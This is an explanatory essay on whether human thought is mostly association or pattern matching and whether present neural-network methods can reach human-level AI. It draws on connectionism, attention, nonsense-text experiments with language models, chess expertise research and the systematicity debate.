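# Does human-level AI need new breakthroughs, or is human thinking mostly pattern matching?

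## Two questions and the terms needed to ask them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Engineers build it from a neural network, which is a system of simple connected units, and train it by adjusting the strengths of the connections using a very large number of examples. These programs now hold conversations, write software and solve olympiad problems in mathematics, but researchers disagree about how far the same methods can go. Some expect the methods to lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do, because they think human thinking is itself largely association and pattern matching. Others think it also needs rules, models of the world and ways of learning that present systems lack, so human-level AI will require major new ideas.

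This disagreement involves two questions that people often confuse. The first, from psychology, is what human thinking consists of. The second, from engineering, is whether present AI methods can reach human level. Answering one does not settle the other. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but nobody concludes that people add the way a calculator does. And even if every human thought is a matter of association, brains might form their associations by a procedure nobody has found, and copying it might take a new idea. The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, grants that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person meets, use learning procedures with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways people do not. He therefore makes his argument conditional, asking what follows about people if these systems turn out to be useful models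 of human learning.

The two questions are connected by one common argument against present systems, which is that they only match patterns and that pattern matching cannot amount to thought. That argument would fail if human thinking turned out to be pattern matching too. But its failure would not show that present networks match the right patterns, or learn them well enough.

### From Hume to the neural networks of the 1980s

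The question about human thinking is older than computers. In 1748 Hume, in *Of the Association of Ideas*, named only three principles by which one idea leads to another: resemblance, closeness in time or place, and cause or effect. A picture makes us think of the person it shows, talk of one apartment in a building leads to talk of the others, and thinking of a wound makes us think of pain. In the early twentieth century psychologists studied association in experiments. Ivan Pavlov paired a bell with meat powder until the bell alone made his dogs salivate. Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from boxes, and concluded that an action that brings satisfaction becomes more likely when the same situation returns. B. F. Skinner built on Thorndike's work and extended this approach, called behaviourism, to human language.

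In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Chomsky (1959) attacked the extension, and he meant his criticism to apply to behaviourist accounts of the higher mental processes in general. A person can use the word "Moscow" without ever having been there, so it is unclear what stimulus the word responds to. Almost every sentence people say is a new combination of words, which makes it hard to see as a habit. In the decades that followed, most cognitive psychologists gave up association as their main explanation. Many preferred symbolic processing, in which the mind applies explicit rules to discrete symbols and a rule works the same way whatever the symbols stand for. Association returned in the 1980s with neural networks, which let its defenders build and run models of it.

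An association is a learned link by which one thing brings another to mind because the two occurred together or are alike. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière stress that the link is direct: the thought of salt sets off the thought of pepper with no rule or reasoning in between. For the same reason, argument cannot undo the link, and neither could an offer of $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper. They contrast this with inference, which relies on the form of the premises. From "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", a person can conclude that the match is off, and the same step would work for any other subject. An associative step does not rely on such a form. In their example, a person goes from the thought that this coffee shop is cold to the thought that Russia should annex Idaho, perhaps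 only because that person associates Idaho with cold.

Mandelbaum and Millière also separate four claims that the word "associationism" covers. These concern how creatures learn, how the mind organizes knowledge, how one thought follows another, and what machinery carries out these processes. A person can consistently accept some and reject the rest. For example, many defenders of symbolic processing hold that the brain is an associative network and that this network runs a rule-following program.

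### How a network stores an association

Each unit in a neural network has an activation and each connection has a weight, both of which are numbers. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of the connection it arrives through, adding up the products, and applying a simple function to the sum, such as one that gives zero below some threshold. The formula is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights, and f is the function.

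For example, a network of three units can model Pavlov's dog. One unit stands for food, one for the bell, and both feed into a third for salivation, which switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes 0.5. The food connection starts with a weight of 1 and the bell connection with a weight of 0, so food produces salivation and the bell does nothing. Hebbian learning, the oldest learning rule for networks, strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together. If each pairing of bell and food adds 0.1 to the bell's weight, that weight reaches 0.6 after six pairings, and the bell alone switches on the salivation unit. The network stores the association only as this weight, with no explicit rule that bells come before food.

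Modern networks have many layers and mostly learn by backpropagation. This procedure compares the network's output with the correct one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. A weight w changes by −η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size. For a language model, the correct output is the next word in the training text, so nobody has to label it. After "salt and", that word is often "pepper", and each such case adjusts the weights to make "pepper" more probable there.

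A network's interesting behaviour comes from holding many associations in the same weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a famous network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs outside its training set, although it was given no rule for adding "-ed". During training it produced forms like "broked", a kind of mistake children also make. In a dispute much like the one over today's systems, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network handled some new regular verbs badly, which they took as a sign that networks are good at association but limited with general rules.

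### Attention as recall by likeness

Weights change slowly, over the whole of training. A language model also has to use what stands in the text in front of it, and for this most current models rely on an operation called attention, the core of the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The formula is

softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

For every token (a word or part of a word), the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Here q is the current token's query, the rows of K are the keys of the tokens it can draw on, the rows of V are their values, and d is the length of a query or key. The product qKᵀ gives each of those tokens a score by multiplying the query and the token's key entry by entry and adding the results, so the score is high when the two lists are alike. Longer lists tend to give larger scores whatever they contain, and dividing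 by √d corrects for that. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values. The weights in this average are computed afresh for each text, while the network's connection weights stay fixed.

This example uses invented scores for three of the words that come before "hungry" in the sentence "The dog dropped the ball because it was hungry". When the network processes "hungry", the raw scores are 32 for "dog", 8 for "ball" and 0 for "because". With d = 64, dividing by √d = 8 gives 4, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 58.3, gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The result the network carries forward at "hungry" therefore comes almost entirely from the value stored at "dog".

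Attention is recall by likeness. An ordinary lookup table returns an entry only when the request fits its label exactly, while attention returns a blend of entries, weighted by how well each label fits. One entry can still dominate. If the three scores were 12, 3 and 0, "dog" would get more than 0.999 of the weight, and the result would be almost the same as an exact lookup. Training sets the connection weights that produce queries and keys, so a network can learn to give "hungry" a query that matches the key for "dog", even though the words are not similar. Hume's resemblance was something a person could notice, but in attention, training determines what counts as a resemblance.

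### Three things called pattern matching

Pattern matching, in the broad sense, means responding to an input based on its similarity to patterns already learned. The term covers at least three different abilities, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it to mean different ones.

The simplest is recall of a stored item. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), the psychologist Gary Lupyan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google replaced nearly every word in the first stanza of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" with "BLANK" and found that language models could still identify the poem. The remaining words, with their order and line breaks, were enough because the models had seen the poem in training.

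Matching text to an abstract pattern goes further, because it doesn't require a stored item to match. The same researchers took a sports report on the day it appeared, too late for it to be in the training data, and replaced most of its content words with nonsense. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered "had 88 receptions for 884 yards" from "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". It also named the wrong teams, giving the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins. One would expect this mix of correct and incorrect details from a system that has learned what American football reports are like in general. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas offer such cases as illustrations ahead of fuller results, so the cases show that the ability exists but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

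Programmers use "pattern matching" in a different sense, to mean matching input against a rule that contains variables. In the programming language Prolog, for example, a rule can have empty slots that the program fills with values from the input.

A pair of sentences that Mandelbaum and Millière use, "Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey", brings out the difference. Suppose a system has stored the first together with a consequence, "Audrey owes Max an apology". Now it receives the second. A system that recalls the most similar stored item, and measures similarity by shared words, finds a perfect match and answers that Audrey owes Max an apology, which is backwards. A finer measure that took account of word order could tell the sentences apart, but recall would still have no correct answer to return, because none is stored. A system with the rule "if X wronged Y, then X owes Y an apology"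 sets X to Max and Y to Audrey and gets it right. It would get it right for two names it had never met. (Philosophers call the underlying property of thought systematicity: whoever can think one of these thoughts can think the other.)

Abstract likeness falls somewhere between, and it is the case people disagree about. A network that has learned the general shape of sentences about wrongs and apologies might answer correctly about Max and Audrey, but its sensitivity to content would reveal that it was relying on likeness. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses a pair of problems to show the difference. In the first, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. The second replaces Chicago with a painting. Turning around moves neither of them, so the two problems are equally easy with a rule that applies to any object. The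 Chicago problem may be easier for a system that responds to the whole situation, since a city calls up a map with fixed directions and a painting calls up a room.

The way to tell abstract likeness from a rule, then, is to keep a problem's form and change its content. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that this test is not conclusive, because a system may have a rule but sometimes fail to apply it, and a mechanism that is sensitive to content may happen to produce the same behavior as a rule.

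Some disagreements look smaller once the senses of "pattern matching" are separated. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares people and language models, contrasts pattern matching with flexible reasoning. Its evidence includes an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which looks like a one-way link. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call pattern matching a key ingredient of intelligence, but they are writing largely about abstract similarity, while *The Riddle Riddle* is about responses cued by surface features. Both could be right.

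### What would count as a breakthrough, and as human level

A breakthrough is a new idea that produces an ability that more computation and gradual refinement of existing methods would not have produced. Training the same kind of network on ten times as much text is scaling, and adjusting its step size or cleaning its data is refinement. Calling an idea a breakthrough always requires a judgment about what would have happened without it, which is harder to establish. For example, whether attention was a breakthrough depends on what earlier designs would have done with the same computing power and a few more years of refinement.

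It also needs a sensible reading of "would not have given". If we allow unlimited computation, hardly anything counts as a breakthrough, because a crude method might eventually produce the same result. The comparison has to be with what people could realistically have built. Rothschild shows how much this matters. Popular accounts credit recent progress to faster hardware and larger datasets. He agrees that these mattered, but thinks they would have achieved little if researchers had not first seen that language, image generation and game-playing could all be recast as problems where training data corrects the system's guesses. He calls that a conceptual leap, but someone else could see the same years as one old method applied more widely.

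"Human-level" needs a definition because, without one, both sides can claim to have won. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that the successes of neural networks were mostly confined to pattern recognition, and that there were principled reasons why such models could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Networks have since beaten people at chess and Go and solved olympiad mathematics. Carruthers looks badly wrong if human level means performance on hard intellectual tasks. But if it means learning as people do, from a handful of examples, these results do not settle the matter, because the systems needed enormous amounts of training.

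Human-level AI, as defined at the outset, can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do it. This definition concerns results, so a system may read any amount of text beforehand and need not think as people do. It is compared with people as they actually perform, mistakes included. A great deal of human work consists of picking up an unfamiliar job and getting better at it over months. A system that could not do this would fall short however well it did on the first day, though a list of test scores may not show the problem.

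## The case that thinking is mostly association

People who hold that thinking is mostly association usually accept that people can reason step by step, but they think such reasoning makes up a small part of thought and depends on the rest. Geoffrey Hinton, a psychologist by training who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave the view its best-known form. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an interview recorded in January 2023, he described a person as "a huge analogy machine" that reaches conclusions quickly by likening many things to one another. On this view, deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. In a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Hinton said that people can't really reason this way until they are teenagers.

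Proponents argue that skilled thinking is mostly recognizing what kind of situation one is in. People can give step-by-step accounts of how they reached a conclusion, but they often make these up afterwards, so the accounts are poor evidence that the steps took place. They add that neural networks that learned only patterns have acquired abilities that many experts thought required rules. They conclude that the mind may be simpler than it seemed.

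### Recognition and analogy

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who trained the past-tense network, set out a mechanism for this kind of thinking in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume work they wrote with a group of colleagues. They proposed that a network arrives at an interpretation by settling into the state that best fits many constraints at once. Take a badly written letter that could be an H or an A. People read it as an H in "T?E" and as an A in "C?T", usually without noticing that there was a choice. The group measured how well a state of the network fits with a formula of this kind:

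G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ eᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and eᵢ is the evidence unit i receives from outside. The first sum counts each pair of units once. Suppose the unit for the word "THE" is active, with a weight of 1 to the unit for H and −1 to the unit for A, and the smudged letter gives both letter units evidence of 0.5. Reading the letter as H adds 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to G, while reading it as A adds −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Units switch on and off to raise G, so the network settles on H. If "CAT" is active instead, with the opposite weights, the network settles on A, so it can pick the letter that fits the word without containing a rule about spelling.

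In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), Howard Margolis, a scholar of public policy, argued that judgment, even at its most complex, works the way perception does when we read a smudged letter. In his account, something in the situation cues a pattern, which helps to cue the next one, so what feels like step-by-step reasoning is a series of recognitions.

In *Presidential Lectures*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter goes further and says that analogy is "everything, or very nearly so". He thinks every concept is a bundle of analogies, and that thinking is moving from one bundle to another through further analogies. His best example is the word "shadow". Mountains cast a rain shadow, a dry region on their far side. The circle of green under a tree after a snowfall could be called a snow shadow. A young swimmer whose mother was an Olympian competes in her mother's shadow. Nobody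 learns a definition that covers all of these, yet people understand each immediately. Similarly, someone reading an article about one group violently driving out another may think of the phrase "ethnic cleansing", though the article never uses it. No new case is exactly like an old one, so Hofstadter counts every such match as an analogy.

His research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, does not separate concepts from memories. It counts the memory of a single event as a concept, along with the blurred overlay of a hundred similar events. Neural networks store things similarly, with many examples superimposed in the same weights.

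Hofstadter concedes that his view may be too broad, and it probably is. If every inexact match is an analogy, then a person who applies the rule "if X wronged Y, then X owes Y an apology" is also making one, because she first has to recognize that what Max did was a wrong. It is then hard to find anything the theory rules out. The swimmer's "shadow" also depends on more than overall resemblance, since it requires seeing that the mother is related to her daughter's achievements as a tree is to the snow. Defenders of symbolic processing would describe that relation as structure. Hofstadter's examples make a good case that people constantly fit new situations to old ones, but they don't show what process does the fitting.

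Hinton believes that thinking consists of large patterns of neural activity. He thinks words are only pointers to these patterns, and that similar things have overlapping patterns. In a 2025 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he offered a choice between two absurd claims: that all dogs are female and all cats male, or that all dogs are male and all cats female. Most men in his culture, he says, immediately find the second more natural, without reasoning their way to it. On Hinton's account, this is because the features that "cat" activates in these men overlap more with those for "woman" than with those for "man". Symbols could not produce this reaction, because one can only tell whether two symbols are the same or different.

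### Reasons that people make up afterwards

Margolis distinguished "seeing-that", the quick recognition that produces a judgment, from "reasoning-why", the account a person then gives of how someone could have reached it. He used this distinction to answer the objection that thinking doesn't feel like association, since people can often give reasons for their beliefs that look like premises and conclusions. Those reasons may make a good argument without describing how the person reached the judgment.

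The psychologist Nick Chater develops this idea in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He thinks the brain makes up each thought as it is needed, guided by memories of earlier thoughts, and that it makes up people's explanations of themselves in the same way. Most people suppose that these explanations come from a store of settled beliefs and motives beneath their conscious thoughts, but Chater thinks there is no such store.

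He draws on an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People missed most of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. These explanations could not have come from recalling their reasons for the original choice.

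This is good evidence that people cannot reliably tell a remembered reason from an invented one, but weaker evidence that thinking is mostly association. The experiment does not show how people chose the first face, and they would have been just as unable to report an unconscious rule if they had used one. So the finding mainly removes evidence that the other side might have used. It also concerns a choice for which most people have few reasons. By contrast, someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper leaves a record of the steps, and nobody thinks she invented them afterwards.

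### Abilities that seemed to require rules

When Hinton began his career, most AI researchers thought it was hopeless to try to learn everything in a neural network. They insisted that knowledge had to be innate or take the form of symbolic rules, he recalls in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). Grammar was the leading example. Before his doctorate, Hinton worked on a project that put radio microphones on children aged three to five to test Chomsky's theory that language is innate. The project collected about a sixth of a million utterances, but nobody knew how to analyze them, he told the University of Edinburgh (2024).

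Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point to a 1990 paper by Jeff Elman, who trained a small network to predict the next word and found that it learned to group words into categories such as noun and verb without being given those categories. Today's language models are trained in the same general way and write fluent, grammatical English. Hinton concludes that a learner needs no innate knowledge of language, only a general learning procedure and a lot of language. The models show that such a learner is possible, but it is still unclear whether children learn this way, since a child hears far less language than a model is trained on.

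Recursion was another supposed obstacle. A recursive procedure can pause a task, run itself on a smaller task, and then resume the first one where it left off. Hinton's fellow students in Edinburgh thought this was the essence of intelligence and told him networks couldn't do it. In 1973 he presented one that could. It drew capital letters, and it treated an "I" as a "T" with an extra stroke across the bottom. To draw an "I", it therefore had to pause, draw a "T", and then return to the "I". Both tasks used the same units, so the second wiped out the activity from the first. Hinton added a short-term associative memory that linked whatever units were active together, including some that marked how deeply nested the current task was. When the "T" was finished, the network moved the marker back one level, which restored the earlier pattern by association. However, Hinton had to specify by hand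 what every group of units should do at each moment, because nobody yet knew how to train such a network. The demonstration proved that association can carry out a recursive procedure, but not that it can learn one.

### Recovering meaning from nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give the most striking recent example, in the study that includes the blanked-out "Jabberwocky" and the football report. They replace nouns, verbs and other content words with pronounceable nonsense strings. They generate the strings at random and avoid ones that resemble English words, so a string gives no hint of the word it replaces. They keep the word order, grammatical words like "the" and "if", and endings like "-ed". In the examples they print, a recurring word usually gets the same string each time, which is a further clue. They then ask a language model to translate the result into English.

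One passage explains that federal law in the United States overrides state law. It contains the clause "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint", which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated as "If a state law conflicts with federal law". Gemini also got nearly all of the general explanation right. But the original then discussed labels on hearing aids, and Gemini wrote about warnings on cigarettes. The passage had appeared in the supplement to a published paper, so Gemini could have been trained on it. The researchers doubt that it was retrieving the text, because no model they tested ever recovered the mention of hearing aids.

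They also tried a harder version that replaced every content word with "BLANK", so repeated strings no longer gave a clue. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the legal principle and correctly named the state as Massachusetts. Nothing in the blanks points to Massachusetts, so the model must have drawn on something it had stored, perhaps this passage or the state's real legal battles over tobacco. It seems to have both matched an abstract pattern and recalled a particular fact, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

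For this reason, the texts that could not have been in the training data matter most, including the football report, a Reddit post only a few days old, and unpublished writing. The Reddit post asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 reconstructed it as a question about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. The model got the subject wrong but the situation right: a couple buys something because of what it was shelved next to, tries a little at home, reads the label, and then finds only conflicting answers. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about whether Dutch smoked beef counts as raw meat. In an unpublished story, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair". The nonsense sentence could mean almost anything by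 itself, so the model had to rely on surrounding sentences that were also mostly nonsense.

These cases don't establish a success rate, and the full results are not out yet. The researchers plot scores for 150 passages of about 250 words each, using another model to measure how similar each translation is in meaning to its original, but they call this a rough metric. The examples do rule out the idea that a language model only searches stored text, because there was no entry for "zawk" to find.

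Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also want to learn about people from the study, but here the evidence is more indirect. They follow the linguist Adele Goldberg, who argued in 1995 that speakers learn a large stock of patterns, from fixed idioms like "kick the bucket" to templates like the one shared by "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". This would explain why anyone who reads "The gostak distims the doshes" knows that doshes can be distimmed. People can even play a text adventure game written in this kind of language. But they seem to be much worse than the models at recovering the meaning of the passages in the study, and the researchers say they don't know why. They suspect that people and models use the same process, the one that lets us read blurred print from the words around it. That is plausible, but a task that the models do far better than people is weak evidence that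 the two think alike.

### Is the mind simpler than it seemed?

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer behind Mathematica, argued in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023) that if a network of simple units can write a good essay, then writing essays must be computationally easier than anyone had supposed. He concluded that human language and the thinking behind it must follow simpler patterns than people had thought. He did not extend this to all thinking. He holds that many computations have no shortcut and have to be worked through step by step, and he expected ChatGPT to need outside tools for those.

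Hofstadter's change of mind was more surprising, because he had been a prominent critic. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes a passage from about a year earlier in which he collected silly questions that OpenAI's GPT-3 had answered badly and concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers. Then, in a podcast interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. It made him feel that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had believed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and machines. (Readers replied that a language model does have a kind of loop, since it reads each word it has written before producing the next.)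 He still had reservations about the technology, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him that same summer calling it a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities.

Hofstadter's reversal carries some weight because it went against what he had said publicly and clearly wished were true. But it is still one person's reaction to what the systems could do, and he had no new evidence about how people do the same things. Wolfram's inference also has a gap. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, so the regularities such a network learns are simple only compared with something even more complex. And if a network trained on patterns ended up with something like rules inside it, its success would not show that thinking can do without rules. Experiments on what networks learn would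 have to settle whether that happens.

Hinton is more cautious about whether present methods are enough. He told Mounk that making networks larger still improves them but runs into practical limits, and that he expects more scientific breakthroughs like the transformer. He also pointed out that brains have far more connections and far less experience than these networks, and that nobody knows how a brain determines which connections to strengthen.

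### Chess

Chess is a good test of the claim that skill is mostly recognition. It seems to be a game of pure calculation, and players have numerical ratings, so researchers can compare skill precisely.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master typically got around 16 right at the first attempt and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, and everyone remembered only a few. The master's advantage therefore came from seeing familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw separate ones, not from a better memory in general. Simon and Chase estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such groups. On their theory, recognizing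 a group also brings to mind a move worth considering.

The study had only one master, and the contrast between real and random positions turned out to be slightly less sharp than it suggested. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled many later experiments and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better. They attributed this to small familiar patterns that turn up by chance, which fits the theory. A bigger limitation is that remembering a position is different from choosing a move in it.

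Bruce Burns's *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004) used results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. A player who makes 40 moves has an average of 7.5 seconds for each, which leaves little time to look ahead. Performance in blitz still accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although they had less than 5 percent of the normal time. If skill came mainly from slow calculation, blitz should have changed the usual ranking of players much more.

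The 81 percent figure describes differences between players, so it doesn't show that chess is 81 percent recognition. If players who recognize more patterns also calculate better, perhaps because they have practised more, blitz results will predict ratings even if slow games depend heavily on calculation. A strong player can also check a few replies in 7.5 seconds, so blitz can involve calculation too.

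Other studies show that looking ahead matters. Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas (2007) compared games at different speeds on an online chess server and found that the difference between two players' ratings predicted the result less well in faster games. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important to strong players as to weak ones. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked players to think aloud about chess problems, and compared the first move each player mentioned with the one finally chosen. An expert's first idea is usually much better than a weaker player's, as the recognition theory predicts, but both groups chose better moves by thinking longer.

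The history of chess computers shows how little a machine's success can reveal about people. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studied with him, explains why in a 2019 book that readers quote at length in the comments on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. The psychologist and chess champion Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that experts rely on quickly recognizing kinds of position, and that programs without this ability would never reach the top. Hearst was right about how people play, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Hofstadter later admitted he was "dead wrong".

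In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to estimate how good each legal chess move is from the position alone (*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). It then played the move with the highest estimate, without examining any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though it did considerably worse against other programs. The network reached that level without doing the usual kind of calculation during the game, even though calculation was supposed to be essential to playing that well.

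However, the transformer learned from a program that searches ahead. The researchers took moves from ten million games and labelled them with evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The transformer learned to predict those evaluations without searching. Its success shows that recognition can capture a great deal of chess skill once something else has discovered it, but not that recognition could have discovered that skill itself.

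This objection applies to people as well. Masters learn their patterns partly by analyzing games, calculating variations and finding out which of their first impressions were wrong. Hinton described the same process to Mounk when he explained AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. One of its networks suggests promising moves, a search follows those moves further into the game, and the program adjusts the network whenever the search shows it was wrong. Hinton compared the search to conscious reasoning and the network to intuition, and said that people, too, use reasoning to correct their intuitions. If so, the layer of reasoning may be thin in that people spend little time on it, but much of what they later recognize at a glance depends on it.

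## The case that thinking needs rules, symbols and models of the world

Defenders of rules and symbols agree that people constantly recognize patterns, but they think recognition doesn't explain two abilities. People can recombine what they know into thoughts they have never had before, and they can work out what would happen in situations they have never seen. Defenders usually explain recombination by saying that the mind contains symbols, which keep their meaning when they move to a new position, and prediction by saying that it contains a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Many researchers believe in both, but one of the most prominent critics of present AI wants world models and has little interest in symbols.

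### The argument from systematicity

The best-known attack on the networks of the 1980s came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
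3. Symbol systems explain it, because they build both thoughts from the same parts in the same way.
4. Associative networks either fail to explain it or explain it by implementing a symbol system.
5. Therefore, at the level of thoughts, the mind is not an associative network.

To show what unsystematic knowledge would be like, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same is true of thoughts, even in animals without language. They were prepared to bet that few animals would be found that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but can never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Reasoning has no such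 gaps either. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he went with one other person, or with three, can also infer it from a sentence saying that he went with two.

A symbol system produces this result easily. If its grammar allows any sentence made of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then it allows both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". The words must also mean the same thing in both sentences. Words in an idiom don't keep their usual meanings, so knowing what "kicked the bucket" means doesn't help someone understand "kicked over the bucket".

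In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, each thought is a single node with no parts, so a network can have a node for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John". Splitting the thought into features such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" doesn't solve this, because "John as lover" then has no more in common with "John as loved" than with an unrelated feature such as "has a handle". A modeller can add the missing nodes, but could just as easily leave them out.

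Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could describe the machinery underneath thought. An ordinary computer is a network of elements that switch on past a threshold, and it still runs programs that manipulate symbols. They also allowed that mental rules could be wired in rather than written down in the head, as long as the structures the rules operate on are explicit.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that this concession exposes a flaw in the argument. If a network can implement a symbol system, then some networks have systematic thoughts, so an argument against networks in general must be wrong. He thought the mistake was to overlook distributed representations, in which each thought is a pattern of activity across many units and different thoughts use the same units. Such a pattern could have structure that a single unit lacks, although researchers still had to show how.

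### Binding roles to fillers

In work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) offered a method for recording which thing fills which role, which researchers call binding. In "Ann loves Bob", Ann fills the role of lover and Bob the role of loved. Suppose a network represents Ann by the numbers (1, 2) and Bob by (3, 4). If it adds the two lists, it gets (4, 6) for both "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann".

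Smolensky's method gives the roles their own lists of numbers. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies every number in the person's list by every number in the role's list, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. It then adds the results for the whole thought:

Ann ⊗ lover + Bob ⊗ loved

If lover is (1, 1) and loved is (1, −1), then Ann ⊗ lover is (1, 1, 2, 2) and Bob ⊗ loved is (3, −3, 4, −4). They add up to (4, −2, 6, −2). "Bob loves Ann" comes out as (4, 2, 6, 2), so the two thoughts are now different. (The verb would have a role of its own, but it is the same in both sentences and the example leaves it out.)

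The network can also recover the parts. To find the lover in (4, −2, 6, −2), it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover role, (1, 1), and adds within each pair. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 6 − 2 = 4. Halving these, to correct for the size of the role's list, gives (1, 2), which is Ann. The same procedure with (1, −1) gives 6 and 8, and then (3, 4), which is Bob. The answers are exact because the two role lists were chosen not to interfere with each other. If a network has to use more roles than it can keep separate, the answers become inexact.

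Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, points out that once a network of this kind has the lists for the people, the verb and the roles, it can build "Jack loves Jill", "Jill loves Jack" and every other such combination. Yet the finished list doesn't contain the list for Jack the way the written sentence contains the word "Jack". In the example above, the numbers for Ann appear nowhere in (4, −2, 6, −2). Guarini concludes that the network accounts for systematicity without implementing a symbol system, because in a symbol system the whole always contains its parts.

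Fodor and his fellow philosopher Brian McLaughlin had already replied to Smolensky in 1990. They objected that a list of numbers can be split into a sum in countless ways, so nothing makes Ann one of its real parts. They also argued that systematicity was optional in a network. An engineer could wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" only if it can represent "b loves a", but could equally well wire one that can represent "a loves b" only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

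Guarini answers that a symbol system also needs wiring that splits "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". Guarini also says that networks in general may be neutral about systematicity, but tensor product networks are not. This seems right, and symbol systems are neutral in the same way. For example, a grammar could allow only "John" as the subject of "loves". Fodor and Pylyshyn got systematicity out of symbols by adding to the bare idea of a symbol the sensible assumption that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same category in every position.

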